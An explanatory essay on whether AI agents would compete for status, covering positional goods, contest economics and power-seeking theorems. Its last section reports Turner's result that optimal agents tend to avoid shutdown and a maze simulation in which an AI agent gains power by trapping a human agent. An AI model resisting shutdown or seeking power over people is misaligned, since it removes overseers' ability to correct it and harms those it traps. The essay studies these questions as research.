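# Status-seeking and competition for rank as strategies for AI agents

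## What status is, and four reasons an artificial agent might compete for it

Status is an agent's rank in the eyes of others who treat it better or worse because of that rank. People compete for status at school, at work, in sport and in politics, partly because they care about it, and evolution probably explains much of why they care. An AI agent has no such evolutionary history, but it may still have to deal with people or other AI agents who choose partners, grant influence or share out resources by rank. The question is whether an agent that does not care about rank would still compete for it.

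The operator of a market or forum can end competition for rank by changing what rank brings, if agents pursue it only for those benefits. The change achieves little if an agent values rank for its own sake. LLM agents, which are large language models that take actions as well as answer, are a further complication because they learn mostly from human text, which is full of people competing for status.

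### Status, reputation and power

Reputation is what others believe about an agent from its past conduct, and power is control over resources that others value. Status differs from both. In a hospital, the clerk who schedules the operating theatre has power over the surgeons because she decides which days they work, though nobody defers to her. A young surgeon whose patients recover well has a reputation for good work, and every surgeon on the ward could have that reputation at once. The head of department has status. Colleagues let him speak first and give him first choice of the trainees, and they may continue to do so for years after his own results have slipped.

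*Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) defines a social hierarchy as an implicit or explicit rank order of individuals or groups on some dimension that they value. It defines power as control over valued resources and status as the respect one has in others' eyes. But an agent that is indifferent to respect itself has no reason to compete for respect alone. If colleagues admire someone but treat her exactly like everyone else, her rank has no consequences. The definition of status therefore has to include the treatment that goes with the rank.

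Reputation and status can also have different effects. In *Getting What You Need*, Ertug and Castellucci (2013) studied NBA teams and players, treating reputation as based on observed past actions and status as based on relative position in a hierarchy. They found that a player's reputation did more than status to improve the quality of the team's play, while status did more to increase its revenue. Teams that fell short of their own quality goals tended to prefer players with high reputation, and those that fell short on revenue tended to prefer players with high status. This evidence comes from only one sports league, but it matters for any agent that depends on being chosen. Good work and high standing attract different buyers, so an agent may have reason to invest in standing even where this does not improve its work.

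Status also tends to reinforce itself. Magee and Galinsky argue that it creates expectations and opportunities that favour those who already have an advantage. If so, an early lead is worth more than its immediate benefits, and an agent that plans ahead has a reason to compete for rank before it brings any benefit.

### Positional goods

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of his book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch (1976) asked why rich societies do not feel richer. He answered that growth supplies more of most things, but not more social distinction, exclusive access or leadership positions. He called these goods positional but never defined the term precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from the book's use of the term. On this definition, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can grow little or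 not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. For some, such as paintings by old masters, the limit is physical. For others it is social. A status symbol no longer marks status if everyone owns one, and crowds spoil an undiscovered holiday spot.

Such goods are called "positional" because who gets them depends on how people rank in something else, such as qualifications or money. If three attractive jobs are open and many people apply, the jobs go to the three most qualified applicants.

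This can happen without envy. Suppose ten households want one of three houses that give access to the sea. They want to swim and don't care what their neighbours own. The houses go to the three households that can pay most, so each household has a reason to earn more than the others. If all ten work longer hours and double their income, the same three households get the houses and all ten have less free time. Tyssedal considers it one of the book's central insights that wasteful competition for position can arise even if nobody cares about status, because a fixed supply of a good that people want for its own qualities is enough to cause it. Drissen's *A Losing Game* quotes Hirsch's well-known description of the result, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better."

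Philosophers mostly use another definition. *More on Positional Goods*, a 2004 blog post by Harry Brighouse, defines a good as positional when its absolute value to its holder depends on how much of it the holder has compared with others. Education is the standard example. A bachelor's degree helps its holder find work if few other applicants have one, but helps much less if most of them have a master's. The degree loses this value even if its holder doesn't resent anyone.

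The two definitions apply to different parts of the same competition. Drissen gives the example of Ana and Ben, who both want to lead their political party. There is only one post, so it is positional in Hirsch's sense. Their qualifications are not in fixed supply, but Ana's help her less if Ben improves his, so they are positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense. An agent that seeks a scarce post can therefore end up competing for qualifications, ratings or titles it would otherwise have no use for.

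Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game, in which winners gain exactly what losers lose. Drissen objects that this is hardly ever true of positional goods as philosophers now understand them. She prefers the term "win-lose", meaning that one party can become better off only by making another worse off, but the amounts need not match. Her correction is worth keeping because a rival prize, a benefit that one agent can have only if another goes without it, may be worth much more to one agent than to another.

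Few goods are purely positional. In *Note Biografiche*, Donald Hirsch looks back on his father's book after twenty-five years and points out that wider education may raise the productivity of a whole economy while also sorting people into better and worse jobs. He also notes that a rule can make a good positional, as would happen to the right to emit carbon if governments agreed on a strict and permanent cap on emissions. Rules can also make goods positional for artificial agents, whose environments consist largely of rules somebody wrote. For example, a platform creates ten prizes for sellers to compete over if it shows buyers only ten of them, but not if it shows them all in random order.

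The philosopher Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, adds a distinction that separates two reasons for wanting rank. With "position-sensitive" goods, the link between relative position and value is contingent. Having more education than others leads to better jobs only because employers hire that way, and Cass quotes Brighouse and Swift's suggestions for loosening the link, including equal wages and allocating jobs by lottery. "Position-defined" goods consist in a relative position, such as first place in a race. Nobody can hand out more first places, or detach the value of winning from beating the others, without replacing the good with something else. Cass places status itself in this second group, but others can grant or withhold the benefits that come with status on any basis they like. An agent that wants only those benefits may therefore be content with a lottery,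 while one that wants to be first will not.

### Why people care about rank for its own sake

Anthropologists and psychologists distinguish two ways people gain rank. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) call them dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, and prestige, which is deference that others give freely. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich trace dominance to aggression, threats and intimidation, and prestige to competence or the ability to produce benefits. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to social networks in rural Colombia in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*.

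Dominance is easy to explain, since an animal that can frighten its rivals gets the food. Prestige is harder to explain, because people defer without being forced. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White start from the fact that humans learn much of what they know by copying. Those who could pick out the most successful people and copy them did better than those who copied at random. Copying a skill well requires time close to the person who has it. So, they argue, learners also evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with the people they had chosen to copy, offering deference in exchange for access. In *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, Cheng lists further benefits that prestigious people may provide in return, such as motivating the group to cooperate. Cheng also suggests that prestige hierarchies probably shaped the evolution of human emotions.

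People may also pursue rank for its own sake, even though in this story it mattered for what it brought. Natural selection works on behaviour and its results, whether or not the animal understands the connection. The benefits of rank arrive late and from many different people, so an individual who had to calculate them each time would often miscalculate. A feeling that rewards rank directly could produce the useful behaviour with less effort, much as a taste for sweetness leads animals to calories without any knowledge of nutrition. Such a feeling would persist in situations where rank brings nothing. This last step is an inference from how selection generally works, and the theory of prestige does not by itself establish it.

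It is hard to tell from everyday behaviour how much people seek status for its own sake and how much for its benefits. Someone who gives up money for standing may value standing for itself, or may expect it to bring other benefits later. People also give up standing for money. Telling the two motives apart requires cases where rank is separated from its usual benefits, and these are easier to arrange for an artificial agent than for a person.

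### Rank as a means to other goals

An agent that doesn't value rank for its own sake could still conclude that rank would help it achieve its other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. The usual examples are resources and self-preservation. A system that proves theorems and one that runs a railway both do better with more computing power, and neither can do much toward its goal after someone switches it off.

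Rank belongs on the list of convergent means only for populations in which enough agents choose their partners or divide their resources by rank. A machine alone on an island could use electricity but would have no use for rank, which has effects only through others who act on it. Rank is also relative. A new power station can give every agent more electricity, but no investment can move every agent up the same ranking, so if many agents find rank useful, their interests conflict.

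An agent may not compete for status even when status would be useful to it. It may fail to see the advantage, or competing may take more resources than the advantage is worth, since agents in a contest spend resources to raise their chance of winning a rival prize and the losers do not get those resources back. Formal results on the subject mostly concern power, and whether they also apply to rank among several agents is a separate question.

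### Four explanations and four tests

When an artificial agent competes for rank, there are four main explanations to consider.

- Drive: the agent values rank for its own sake.
- Strategy: the agent pursues rank only for what rank brings, and stops when it brings nothing.
- Imitation: the agent acts as human text, a persona or a prompt suggests someone in its place would act.
- Selection: training kept whatever behaviour won comparisons, whether or not the agent represents winning as a goal.

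All four reasons can produce the same behavior in ordinary conditions. An agent that spends its budget on a "top seller" badge might like being top, expect the badge to bring more orders, be playing the part of an ambitious merchant, or be repeating what earned a high score in training. The table shows what each explanation predicts when conditions change.

| Change in conditions | Drive | Strategy | Imitation | Selection |
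|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank stops bringing benefits | Competition continues | Competition stops once the agent learns of the change | Competition continues if a person in that role would carry on | Competition continues until further training removes it |
| Observers leave | The agent looks for new observers or another way to rank itself | Display stops, unless observers may return | Display depends on whether the scene still calls for it | Display continues if the cues present in training remain |
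| A cheaper route to the agent's goal opens | The agent keeps pursuing rank | The agent takes the cheaper route | The agent takes the route that the role suggests | The agent keeps to the route that won in training |
| The marker of rank has no meaning in human culture | Competition appears once the agent learns that the marker shows rank | Competition appears if the marker brings benefits | Competition weakens or disappears | Competition appears if the marker went with winning in training |

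Removing the benefits of rank is the most direct way to test whether an agent seeks rank from a drive or as a strategy. An experimenter keeps the ranking but cuts its link to any reward, as in Brighouse and Swift's lottery for jobs. For example, a leaderboard still shows which seller is first, but orders are now assigned to sellers at random. The agent needs a fair chance to discover this, because a strategic agent will keep competing until it notices, and a hasty observer could mistake its strategy for a drive.

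The removal of observers needs more careful interpretation. Status depends on how others regard the agent, so when they leave, the agent loses both its rank and the benefits of that rank. An agent with a drive for status would then have a reason to seek a new audience, while an agent that pursues status as a strategy would have one only if the new audience had something to offer. Records complicate this further, because an agent that expects somebody to read the log later still has an observer, and its continued display is consistent with strategy.

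An experimenter can leave the benefits of rank in place but add an easier way to get them, so that rank is no longer necessary. Suppose an agent needs computing time, which the operator has so far given to the highest-ranked agents. The operator now also gives it to any agent that files a request. A strategic agent files the request. If an agent still gives things up for rank, it either values rank itself, is following a role or a trained habit, or has some other use for rank that the experimenter missed. The last possibility is hard to exclude in open settings, where rank can help with many things.

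An unfamiliar status marker mainly tests the imitation explanation. A language model has met the meanings of designer clothes, job titles and follower counts many times in its training text, but a blue square next to an agent's name has no such meaning. Human groups vary in what they rank by. Magee and Galinsky cite research in which conscientiousness predicted rank in an engineering firm and extraversion predicted it in a consulting firm. A group could therefore rank its members by blue squares, provided they act on the ranking. If agents compete for the squares only when the squares bring benefits, strategy becomes the better explanation. A prompt that calls the square a "prestige badge" would spoil the test by supplying the cultural meaning it was meant to exclude.

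More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Drive and strategy describe what the agent is after now, while selection describes how the behaviour came about, and the human case may well involve both selection and drive. Evolution probably gave people a desire to win that persists without the rewards, and training could do the same to an artificial agent, or it could leave only a fixed habit. One way to distinguish a drive from a habit is to block the usual means of gaining rank. An agent with a drive should look for other means, including ones that training never rewarded, whereas an agent with a habit should keep repeating the old moves or stop.

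## Economic models in which rank is only a means

Economists have built models showing that people can compete for rank for purely strategic reasons, even if nobody values it for its own sake. These models can also be used to estimate the losses from this competition and to identify rules that would reduce them.

### Saving for a good marriage

Markets do not allocate everything people care about. *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1992) treats status as a ranking that determines how well a person does outside the market. Their 1991 working paper's examples of what markets do not allocate include a respectful audience and a favourable place in church, but the model is about marriage.

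Each generation in the model consists of men and women who live for one period, marry, and have a son and a daughter. Every woman has a talent that she cannot sell but that benefits both her and her husband. The amount of talent is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across women. A couple consumes part of its wealth and leaves the rest to the son. The parents care about their own consumption, the wife's talent and the son's welfare, but not about rank itself.

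A woman who receives several proposals accepts the richest man, because the couple will share his wealth. The richest man therefore marries the most talented woman, the next richest marries the next most talented, and so on. A son's marriage prospects depend on whether he is richer than other sons, so his parents have a reason to leave him more than they would if somebody assigned him a wife.

The simplest version has two generations, and all the fathers start equally rich. Their sons marry women of different talent, but any father could have saved as much as any other. All the fathers must therefore be equally well off in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only his own behaviour. So a father whose son marries a more talented woman must have given up enough, by saving more, to cancel the advantage.

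Suppose utility is logarithmic and fathers give their sons' welfare the same weight as their own. If a father consumes a share s of his resources and his son marries a woman of talent j, his utility is ln s + ln(1 − s) + j, plus a constant. The father at the bottom, whose son marries a woman of talent 0, has nothing to compete for and consumes half. For every other father to be as well off as he is, s(1 − s) must equal e^(−j)/4. The father whose son marries the woman in the middle then consumes about 19% of his resources, and the father of the richest son about 10%. No father gains from his son's better marriage, because competing for it lowers his utility by as much as the marriage raises it.

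In the full model, families start with different wealth and the competition never ends. Cole and colleagues prove that no family changes its rank, although almost every family saves more than it would without the competition. If one family stopped saving extra, its sons would marry worse, so none stops. The extra saving tends to be larger where wealth is more equal, because a small additional bequest then overtakes many rivals. Over the generations, this distortion of saving disappears if extra consumption loses its value slowly, but grows if it loses its value quickly.

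### When birth decides the match

Cole and colleagues then keep the people and their preferences the same but change the social norm. In what they call the aristocratic equilibrium, a son inherits his father's rank, and a man marries the woman whose talent corresponds to his rank, however rich he is. If he marries anyone else, his descendants permanently fall to the lowest rank. Saving more no longer gets a son a better wife, so families save exactly what they would if all marriages were fixed in advance.

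The norm lasts only if people don't gain by breaking it. A rich man of low rank may propose to a talented woman who would enjoy his wealth. If she cares enough about her descendants, she refuses, because her son would lose his rank. But people near the bottom have little rank to lose, so this hardly deters them. Cole and colleagues therefore also assume that wealth is very unequal at the lower end, which prevents a poor man from saving enough to tempt a woman above him.

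Even then, if several generations of one family save more than the norm prescribes, a descendant may become rich enough to profit from breaking it. Cole and colleagues still find the equilibrium plausible because, for any chosen number of people, there is a distribution of wealth under which that many would have to deviate first. They don't explain why a society ends up with one norm or the other.

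Comparing the two equilibria is a theoretical version of the test that removes the benefits of rank. Some families are richer than others in both, but they compete over wealth only where wealth decides marriages. Similarly, if an operator assigned computing time by date of registration, AI agents that seek rank as a strategy should stop competing for it. The operator's rule would be easier to enforce than the aristocracy's, because software can apply it directly instead of relying on each participant's fear of losing rank.

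### The case for and against a taste for rank

An economist could model the same saving behaviour more simply by assuming that families enjoy being richer than their neighbours. Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, takes the evolutionary case for such a taste seriously, since high-ranking animals in many species get more food and mates.

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the economist Robert Frank (2005) adds physiological evidence. For example, testosterone rises in a tennis player after a decisive win and falls in the loser. He also cites Neumark and Postlewaite's research on sisters, which found that women were more likely to look for a job, by 16 to 25 percent, if their husbands earned less than their sisters' husbands did.

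The finding about sisters is weaker evidence for a taste for rank than it looks. Postlewaite describes friends who eat out together and split the bill. Richer friends choose more expensive restaurants, so a person with richer friends works more to pay for the dinners, and an observer may mistake this for an attempt to gain status. Sisters also share holidays and celebrations, and perhaps the poorer sister needs money to keep taking part. The hormonal evidence is harder to explain this way, but it concerns bodies, so it gives no reason to expect a taste for rank in a system without a body.

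Postlewaite has two objections to assuming that people want rank for its own sake. First, economists who can assume any desire can explain any behaviour, so their models rule nothing out. Second, it is unclear which desires evolution would have given people. A desire to be strong or fast is plausible, but a desire for advanced degrees hardly is, and what earns status varies between societies and over time.

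If people instead care about rank because of its benefits, their concern should change when those benefits change. For example, if people buy expensive cars to show potential partners wealth that would otherwise be hidden, they should spend more on cars in large communities, where people know less about each other's finances. Newcomers should also spend more than established residents. Postlewaite had not tested these predictions and warned that people who move may differ from those who stay. Similarly, if AI agents display their abilities in order to win customers, they should do so less once an operator publishes reliable test results.

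He also considers an intermediate case, in which parents who care only about their children's consumption may still teach them to want to be richer than others, because the children might not see what wealth brings or might prefer leisure. The children then want to be richer than others for its own sake, although their parents instilled that desire as a means to consumption. A developer who rewards an AI agent for winning, only because winning helps with the task, could instil a drive to win in the same way.

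### What a contest wastes

The marriage model is poorly suited to measuring waste because the extra savings still exist and a later generation can consume them. In the standard contest model, the spending is lost. *The theory of contests*, a survey of such models, defines a contestant's payoff as its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its effort. In the most common version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

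Suppose an operator will give 100 hours of computing time to one of several agents. Each agent can spend hours it already has on improving its rank, for example by producing demonstrations that have no other use. If an agent spends x hours, the others together spend Y, and the prize is V, its expected gain is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

The agent should keep spending until one more hour adds exactly one hour to its expected prize, which happens when V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n identical agents, the others together spend (n − 1)x. Putting this into the condition gives

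x = V(n − 1)/n².

Two agents therefore spend 25 hours each, or 50 in total, and each can expect to gain 25. Ten agents spend 9 hours each, or 90 in total. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning 100 hours, worth 10 on average, so its expected gain is 1. If none of them had spent anything and the operator had picked a winner at random, each would have expected to gain 10.

No agent can do better by changing only its own hours. An agent that spends no hours while the other nine spend 9 each has no chance of winning. If it spends 18, its expected gain falls to about 0.2, because the extra hours outweigh the value of the better chance.

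The calculation assumes that the agents are identical, meet only once, and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. It also assumes that their effort is useless to everyone else. If the demonstrations produced software that other people wanted, some of the 90 hours would not be wasted.

Agents waste less when they are unequal. If there are two agents and the same effort costs the weaker one three times as much, the stronger wins three times out of four and the total cost falls from 50 to 37.5. The stronger can expect to gain 56.25 and the weaker 6.25. Leppala lists other changes to the standard model that reduce the share of the prize wasted, including risk aversion and collusion in repeated contests. But he also shows that with several winners this share can fall while total effort rises, so the share can be a misleading measure of the social cost.

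Other changes make the waste worse. Many rankings are more sensitive to effort than the share rule. A leaderboard, for example, puts the best score first however small its lead. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins outright and everyone pays, and *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that such auctions waste the entire prize on average. The same happens when the share rule is changed to square each agent's spending or raise it to a higher power. According to *Success functions in large contests* (2024), the wasted fraction can also depend on the size of the prize when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, though it does not in the classic contest with linear costs.

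*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) concerns players who overestimate what their effort achieves. Overconfidence attracts more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, increasing it further reduces spending.

Agents shaped by selection may also spend more than agents that calculate. Leininger points out in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that contestants can waste the whole prize if evolutionary stability decides how much they spend, because selection rewards doing better than rivals. Suppose each of the ten agents spends 10 hours, so that none gains anything on average. An agent that cuts its spending to 9 can expect to gain about 0.09, but each of its rivals now gains about 0.10. The agent is better off than before but still comes last, so training that kept only the best performers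 would remove it. Total spending would settle at 100 hours, instead of the 90 that calculating agents would spend.

### Taxes, lotteries and equal budgets

When the ten agents spend 9 hours each and one of them spends a tenth hour, its chance of winning rises from 10% to about 11%. This is worth about 0.99 hours to that agent, and the other nine together lose the same amount. Frank calls this kind of loss a positional externality, because it falls on others when someone improves their relative position. Like the positional competition Hirsch described, it does not depend on envy. For example, parents have to keep up with what their community spends on housing, or their children will go to below-average schools.

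Frank illustrates the resulting distortion with two choices. Most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Competition therefore leads people to buy too much housing and take too little leisure. If an operator ranks agents on some tasks but not others, the agents would probably neglect the unranked tasks in the same way.

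Frank recommends taxing positional spending and compares such taxes to pollution fees. The table applies a tax and two lotteries to the example of ten agents and 100 hours. In the third row, the operator gives away 50 hours by lottery and lets the agents compete for the other 50.

| Rule | Hours wasted | Tax revenue in hours | Expected gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest alone | 90 | 0 | 1 |
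| Contest with a 100% tax on spending | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Half by lottery, half by contest | 45 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Lottery alone | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The tax doubles the price of effort, so each agent makes half the effort and pays as much as before. The agents benefit only if the operator returns the revenue in a way that does not reward spending. The tax must also fall on the competition for rank. Postlewaite argues that an income tax may hardly change how much people work if they work mainly for rank, since everyone pays it and the order stays the same. An income tax leaves both the effort and the benefits of rank untaxed. To tax the competition itself, the operator has to tell wasteful effort from useful effort, which may be difficult if an agent uses the same computing time for both.

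The lottery cuts spending in proportion to the share of the prize it gives away, and the operator can run it without any information about effort. But it ignores ability, so the operator loses out if the contest would have given the hours to the agent best able to use them. The operator would also have to issue tickets to users rather than agents, or users would enter many copies of the same agent.

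Strong competitors have a reason to oppose a lottery. The stronger of the two unequal agents expects 56.25 hours from the contest but would get only 50 from an even draw. Cole and colleagues also describe a hybrid of their two equilibria, in which people in the upper group marry at random within the group and no longer save to compete. Most men are better off in the first generation, but the man at the top is worse off. In the model in *Cardinal Sins?*, the spending pattern that is best for society can also leave the rich with less than they had under competition.

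An operator could also sell the computing time. Postlewaite notes that scarce goods do not cause this kind of inefficiency if complete markets allocate them, because the buyer's payment goes to someone else. When ten households bid for three houses by the sea, the sellers gain what the buyers pay. But a sale favours whoever has the most money.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, proprietary datasets, specialised tools and high-priority slots for running tasks. Both the idea and its standard of fairness, the envy test, come from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The auction passes the test if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

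In the example, the operator could give each agent ten tokens that can only buy computing time. Ten identical agents would each buy ten hours and waste none. This is the average amount they would get from the lottery, but without the risk. An agent with an urgent task could also bid more now and less later.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one to act for them. In another part of their proposal, an agent's usefulness to others is the basis of its status and lets it charge more. If agents can add those earnings to their starting budgets, the budgets will soon differ, and agents will again have a reason to compete for standing. The result about equal wealth in the marriage model suggests that this competition could be intense at the start,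 when a small lead puts an agent ahead of many others.

### Would capable agents agree to stop?

Ten agents that waste 90 hours between them have a good reason to negotiate. If they all agreed to spend nothing and leave the choice to chance, each could expect 10 hours instead of 1. One could object that very capable agents would see this and make a deal, so only agents of limited ability would waste resources on rank. Some critics of Frank take a similar view of people. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on his work, argues that various mechanisms already reduce the waste and that his case depends on voluntary solutions failing.

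Tomašev and colleagues describe a workable deal between two AI assistants that are trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One lets the other have the booking in exchange for virtual currency, which it can later spend on a request its user cares about more. Both can observe the booking and the payment, so neither has to trust the other for long.

A promise not to compete is harder to keep. If nine agents spend nothing, the tenth can spend one minute and win all 100 hours, because its share of total spending is then 100%. More intelligent agents would still face this temptation, and would be more aware that the others face it too. Each agent could leave a deposit that it loses if it is caught cheating. Cheating brings 100 hours instead of an expected 10, so the deposit would have to exceed 90 hours, or 180 if only half the cheats are caught. Few agents may have that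 much to deposit, and effort spent in private may be impossible to detect. An eleventh agent that never joined the agreement could also enter and take the prize.

Private information makes the terms hard to settle. If the two unequal agents know which is stronger, they can find a split that suits both, such as 70 hours for the stronger and 30 for the weaker. But if each knows only its own strength, each has a reason to claim to be the stronger one. If both demand at least 56.25 hours, their demands total at least 112.5 hours, and only 100 are available. An agent can make its demand more believable by spending hours on a display of strength, but this uses up hours that the deal was meant to save.

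In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank says that private solutions are often impractical to negotiate. Some of the obstacles may be smaller for AI agents than for people. Agents might let each other inspect their code and logs, though they would also have to prove that they run the code they show. They might meet often enough to punish a broken promise in later rounds. An operator could hold deposits and exclude newcomers. Private solutions are therefore most plausible where agents can verify each other's spending and someone can enforce their agreements.

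Negotiation can also become a contest. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users, and they expect pressure to negotiate ever more frequently. If each user buys more computing power so that their agent can out-bargain the others, negotiation may take up the time the agents saved by not competing for rank.

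## Whether theorems about power-seeking extend to rank among several agents

In each of the economic models, a social norm or an operator had already attached a prize to rank. Some AI researchers claim more broadly that capable agents with almost any goal would seek power, and several have tried to prove it. If their proofs also covered rank, competition for status would be likely wherever such agents meet, even if nobody had set up a contest.

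### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, humans have the drive because they descend from primates for whom social dominance meant more offspring, and an AI system has no such ancestors. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and have little interest in ruling each other. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly wrote in 2015 that people who fear an AI takeover project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence.

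The opposing argument doesn't depend on such a drive. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable systems would have reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources, whatever they were built for. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates this with a system whose only goal is to produce paperclips. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off.

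Omohundro used the word "drives", but a system that wants resources only to make paperclips is following a strategy. LeCun and Pinker could therefore be right that AI systems have no inborn wish to dominate, even if Omohundro and Russell are right that some systems will seek power. The two sides still disagree about how often power is worth seeking and whether designers can build systems that don't seek it.

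Bostrom comes closest to the question of status in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He observes that people accumulate far more than they need to live, and that much of this is for social reasons, such as gaining status, mates, friends and influence. He argues that a superintelligence without social competition would still have reason to seek more than modest resources, because advanced technology would let it use matter and energy for almost any goal. It could also use them to think faster or to protect itself with backups.

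His answer gives such a system a reason to want resources, but none to want status. Rank therefore needs an argument of its own.

### Power for a single agent

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains it in detail before criticising it. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It gives later rewards less weight, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If R is the agent's reward function, then V*(s) is the total discounted reward it would get by acting perfectly from state s onwards. The power of the state is

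POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent that starts there can do well at many different goals.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one final outcome, and the right door leads to three, from which the agent can pick. The outcomes' values come independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the right door, so the right door is the better choice three times in four. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the average best value is 1/2 behind the left door and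 3/4 behind the right.

The argument also works without independence. Take any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, 6 put the 10 behind the left door and 18 behind the right. Turner and colleagues' theorem relies on this kind of counting. Suppose two choices lead to separate parts of the environment, and the first part contains a copy of the second with the states relabelled. Then the first choice is optimal under at least as many reassignments of the rewards as the second is, whatever the discount factor.

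Shutdown resembles the left door, since a system that is switched off stays in one state for good. An optimal agent would therefore avoid it on most assignments of rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that give great weight to the distant future tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents. They don't prove this, and in the theorem itself the agent that picks the door on the right takes nothing from anyone.

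### Power when several agents act

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) defines power for games with several agents. Each player privately learns its goal, which is drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and then all players act at the same time. A player's power is the best result it could expect if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. Power therefore depends on what the others do. For example, a team member has the most power when its teammates would carry out any request, and the least when they would sabotage every request.

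Their theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In these games, the players' powers add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making its best reply to the others. This follows because a player's best reply gets at least as much reward as its actual play, and the rewards from actual play add up to c. The best-reply rewards add up to exactly c only if no player could have done better.

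For example, suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors for 100 hours of computing time and split the hours if they tie. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 50 hours by changing its play, so their powers add up to 100. If both always play rock, they still get 50 hours each, but either could win all 100 by switching to paper, so their powers add up to 200. Stavrianos and Turner suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and stop making mistakes that others can exploit.

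Once both agents play well, the total amount of power is fixed, so either agent can gain it only at the other's expense. This makes power positional in Hirsch's sense. Suppose the operator changes the rules so that one agent wins all ties. If both choose at random, which is still the best they can do, a third of the games are ties. The favoured agent's power rises from 50 hours to about 67, and the other's falls to about 33.

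The theorem covers a single game with fixed rules, so it doesn't predict that either agent will try to change the rules. It also requires the rewards to be constant-sum, and a fixed supply of resources doesn't guarantee that. *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that theft only transfers resources and elections only transfer power, but the gains and losses people experience from them may be far from equal. Similarly, an hour of computing time may save one agent's project and make almost no difference to another's.

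The contest among ten agents for 100 hours isn't constant-sum either, because the hours they spend competing are lost. If they all agree to spend nothing, each could take nearly all 100 by breaking the agreement, so their powers add up to almost 1,000. When they compete as hard as is rational, each can expect 1 hour at best, so their powers add up to 10.

The other extreme is a game in which all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that each player then has as much power as it could have in the best case, since all the others are pursuing the same goal. The follow-up *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats the two extremes as limiting cases and offers only a hypothesis about the cases in between, where most real groups of agents would fall.

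### Two agents in a maze

In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, used simulations to study this middle ground. He began with a single agent on a grid and found that a short-sighted agent had most power at any junction with several paths nearby, while a far-sighted agent's power was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. He took this as a hint that far-sighted agents would compete, because they would all value the same few cells.

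Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, then put two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze with 31 open cells. The agents had independent goals. Each was assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 for every combination of their positions. The human agent first learned the best way to act while the AI agent moved at random. The researchers then fixed the human agent's behaviour and let the AI agent learn the best way to act against it. They computed both agents' power for every combination of positions and measured the correlation between the two.

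All the correlations were negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

A rule against sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. The rule made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The AI agent had the most power when it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, an advantage that appeared quite suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9. Harris explained in a comment that the AI agent valued having the option to trap the human agent more than actually doing it, since it would then have to stay at the mouth of the corridor and give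 up options of its own.

On a smaller grid of nine cells, the correlation was about −0.5 when the agents' goals were independent. It reached zero only when their goals were positively correlated, at about 0.2. Independent goals were therefore not enough to avoid conflict on this grid, and the agents' goals had to be partly aligned.

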